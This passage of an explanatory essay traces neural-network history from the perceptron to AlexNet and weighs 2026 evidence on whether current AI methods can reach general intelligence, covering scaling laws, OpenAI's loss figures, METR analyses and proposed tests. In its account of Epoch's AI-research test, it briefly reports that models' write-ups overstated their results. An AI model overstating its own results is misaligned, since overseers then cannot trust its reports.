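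The US Navy, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington in July 1958. A perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 learned, after about fifty tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy hoped that in about a year, for $100,000, it would have a perceptron that could read and write.

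A perceptron's output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold. The training procedure weakens the connections that carried a signal if the unit fires when it should not, and strengthens them if it fails to fire when it should. Rosenblatt's group proved that this always works after a finite number of corrections if some set of strengths can do the task.

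For some simple tasks, no such set exists. Suppose that a unit with two inputs should fire when exactly one of them is on. Call the connection strengths a and b, and the threshold t. The unit must fire for either input alone, so a > t and b > t. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so t ≥ 0, and when both are on, so a + b ≤ t. But if a and b are each larger than t, then

a + b > 2t ≥ t,

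which contradicts the requirement that a + b ≤ t.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied networks in which only the final unit learns and each earlier unit takes input from a limited part of an image. Such a network cannot determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one earlier unit takes input from every point. To detect whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs earlier units that take input from more and more points as the image gets larger.

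These theorems are correct, but they don't cover networks that learn in several layers. An extra layer makes the two-input task easy. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and a final unit fires if the first unit is active and the second is not. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of simple units could compute any logical function, but they lacked a good way to train the earlier layers.

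Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be sterile. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they wrote that virtually nothing was known about what networks with a middle layer could compute, but they believed these networks could do "little more than can a low order perceptron". Many researchers later blamed their book, *Perceptrons*, for the decline of neural network research in the 1970s. Minsky and Papert replied that the research had stalled because nobody had found a better learning rule than Rosenblatt's.

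### From backpropagation to 2012

Backpropagation supplied the missing learning rule. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much a tiny change in each connection would change the error. If E is the error and w is the strength of one connection, the training procedure replaces w with

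w − η × (∂E/∂w),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, which gives calculus nothing to work with, so researchers used units whose output rises smoothly.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that middle layers trained this way could form their own useful features, the ability that Selfridge and Neisser had found missing in the programs of the 1960s. But in the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert wrote that "little of significance" had changed since 1969, and predicted that training would become too slow or get stuck as networks grew. They had some evidence for this, because the networks of the time were small and slow to train.

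The result that changed most experts' minds came in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network, now called AlexNet, on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards and about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1986, the Cray-2, could do at most 1.9 × 10⁹ operations per second, so it would have needed

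(5 × 10¹⁷) / (1.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 260,000,000 seconds,

or more than eight years. Nobody in 1986 had the photographs either.

Backpropagation is a central ingredient of today's AI systems, but the optimists of 1986 could not have proved its importance. When it became widely known, nobody could run the experiment that would have shown what it could do. Even eight years on a Cray might not have been enough, because AlexNet also used newer techniques, including a simpler kind of unit that made deep networks easier to train.

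Supporters of other methods were just as confident. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as rules and facts. He too thought the main thing missing was more of the same work. Cyc grew to millions of entries over the following decades without becoming a general intelligence. In the 1980s, an outsider would have had trouble telling which of the two methods needed only more resources.

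### What falling error can predict

Researchers now have a better tool for this than they had in 1986. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its "loss" is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. This is the same logarithmic score that penalises overconfident forecasters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the loss L closely followed the formula

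L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable connections, or parameters, and D is the number of pieces of text used in training. The 1.69 stands for the part of the loss that no amount of scaling would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. A company can therefore estimate how well a huge model will predict text before paying to train it.

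The formula does not predict what the model will be able to do. One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one piece in 10,000 can be predicted only by following a mathematical proof, and that a new model raises the probability it gives to those pieces from 1% to 90%. This would be a great advance in mathematics, but it would lower the average loss by only

ln(0.90/0.01) / 10,000 = 0.00045.

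Another reason is that many tasks succeed only if every step is right. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the task correctly 0.6% of the time. Its success rate rises to 37% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 90% at 99.9%. A steady improvement in single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

The loss also doesn't reflect training that comes after the model has learned to predict text, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal loss. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that after the first models trained to reason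 in this way appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

This makes it hard to say who was right about scaling in 2023. Those who thought bigger models would be enough could call reinforcement learning a refinement, since researchers had used it for decades, while those who thought an idea was missing could say reinforcement learning was that idea.

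### OpenAI's record and METR's analysis

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of its main models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

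Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, reaching 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take more than two years.

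Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the website LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its training for about two years, and when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the company is catching up, and the fast rate should not last.

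The shape of the curve might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces after GPT-4, which can affect the loss, and the sample of code was small.

Indexes of what models can do show no matching acceleration in early 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and that progress in this had kept the indexes rising while the loss was almost flat. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that large-scale reinforcement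 learning had similarly made his company's models much more capable with almost no change in loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among models that anyone can download and that have the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. The loss is therefore a useful measure of one technique, but it cannot show whether all the techniques together are enough.

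Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could link groundbreaking mathematics to a loss of 0.76 only after it had happened.

### The case that ideas are still missing

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey had no question about how many new ideas would be needed or how long they would take, so the 76% could include both people who expected one more idea within two years and people who expected ten over a century.

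Yann LeCun, who helped build the networks that read cheques, thinks that language models cannot reach human level because text contains too little information about the world. He compares them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

about as much as the text used to train a very large language model, which nobody could read in 100,000 years. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change. His comparison shows that children get a lot of data from sight, but not that intelligence requires it. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are born blind grow up intelligent.

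LeCun has also argued that even a small error rate must ruin long answers. If each word has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n words are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-word answer would be free of mistakes less than once in 20,000 attempts. This assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Models trained to reason often do, and a proof checker can catch errors they miss. This is how a mathematician and an AI could produce a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis 17 million lines long.

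Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. He said that language models imitate what people say, have no real goals, and do not learn from what happens after they act. People learn on the job, while a model's connection strengths normally stay fixed once its developers release it. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that general methods that use more computing beat methods built on human knowledge. But Sutton thinks language models depend too much on human knowledge to be the best example of this.

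Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test of this weakness. Models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, and the researchers check whether they improve. By July there was little evidence that they did. This supports Sutton's claim about current systems, but it does not show that fixing the weakness requires a fundamental idea. Developers might fix it with better notes, longer memory and more practice during training.

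Sutskever, who had helped start the era of large networks with AlexNet, told Patel in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an "age of research". He thought that models generalise much worse than people do. A model can excel in programming contests, yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and then bring back the first. He expected systems that could learn as well as people to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

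The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples, and that they need symbolic parts to represent rules and facts explicitly. Computer-checked proofs partly support his view, because the checker is a symbolic program. But the neural network supplies the ideas for the proof, and Marcus's critics were always willing to let networks use ordinary software.

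### The case that present methods may be enough

Not all the optimists of late 2026 believe that scaling alone is enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has often said that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. Even so, *The Free Press Journal* reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that he expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. By this he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to human-level AI.

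His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", for a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. On 25 November Legg put the chance of this before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He had been forecasting a date around 2028 since at least 2011, before AlexNet, largely from trends in computing, so if he is right, he will have predicted the date without knowing the method.

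Patel changed his mind during 2026 about how soon superintelligence would arrive, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. After speaking with Sutton and Sutskever, he had thought it was at least the better part of a decade away, partly because models could not learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

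If Patel is right about AI researchers, machines built with today's methods could find whatever is missing, as they do in *AI 2027*. Early measurements show that AI already speeds up some research work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using a newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. But this task had a clear, easily measured goal, unlike the search for a fundamental idea.

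Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has argued that research needs computing and experiments as well as clever researchers. Suppose that experiments take up 60% of the time a project needs, and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. The project then goes only

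1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1.6

times as fast.

### New theorems, but few new methods

AI's results in mathematics are the strongest evidence that existing techniques can produce new ideas. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. The dispute matters here because filling in the details of someone else's plan is weaker evidence of new ideas than inventing the plan.

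A result from computer science is clearer. Most experts had believed that a logic problem called 3-SAT could be solved only by methods whose running time grows exponentially. They had searched for a faster method for decades and taken their failure as a sign that none existed, which is what Papert called the "unthinkable fallacy". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives such a method and reports that an internal Claude model, an AI built with known techniques, found its core with no human input.

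These problems are easier for AI than most research because people had already stated them precisely and a computer could check an answer at once. Research on AI itself usually lacks at least one of these features, and the results there are much weaker.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI published in October. Epoch picked a recent paper in which human researchers presented a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked models that had never seen the paper to find a method that worked as well, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still didn't match it.

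The standard was hard to meet because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human researchers with the same time and money would also have failed to match it. But the human method was a useful improvement to existing training rather than a fundamental idea. If models cannot yet find improvements of this size unaided, they will have to get much better quickly for Patel's forecast to come true.

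Two other studies found a similar gap. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent beat a published human solution in one run but could not do so reliably. Even an occasional success is encouraging for the optimists, because a company can afford thousands of attempts if it has a cheap way to pick out the good ones.

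### Which tests would settle it?

People have proposed or built several tests that bear on whether the basic techniques exist.

| Test | What success would show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a training method as good as a new human one | AI can supply some of the missing methods | Whether it can find a fundamental idea |
| Derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | Present methods can produce a radically new concept | Whether they can handle ordinary jobs |
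| Get better at an unfamiliar game by playing it | A system can learn after its release | Whether this works for months and in many jobs |
| Do varied office work to an employee's standard | Present methods cover much of intellectual work | Whether they cover the rest |
| Predict which abilities a future model will have | People can extrapolate from present methods | Whether the pattern holds up to human level |

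Hassabis's proposed test uses a model trained only on writing from before 1911. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so the answer would not be in the training data. One difficulty, suggested by MacIntyre's story of the wheel, is that the examiners must ask for a better theory of gravity without revealing what it looks like. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Everything in print before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models are trained on, so the model might fail because it had too little text rather than because the method was wrong.

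The test of office work is easier to interpret. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But a machine that passed such a test in every occupation would already be human-level AI, so the most convincing result would come too late to help a forecaster.

Failing any of these tests is weaker evidence than passing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods are enough. If they are enough, models as early as those of 2026 might still have had an 80% chance of failing Epoch's test of invention. If they are not enough, the chance of failure might have been 98%. After the failure, the probability that present methods are enough is

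(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.45,

or 45%, hardly less than before. Success would have raised it to 91%. People can argue about the numbers, but a technique often fails for years before it works, as backpropagation did.

Of these tests, only predicting abilities in advance could help forecasters judge machines nobody has built yet. OpenAI's forecast of "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is too vague to count. A useful forecast would list specific tasks, such as matching a new human training method or learning a board game by playing it, and give the probability that the first model to reach a loss of 0.70 can do each one. If METR's faster rate continues, OpenAI could have such a model early in 2027, so anyone making this forecast has only a few months.
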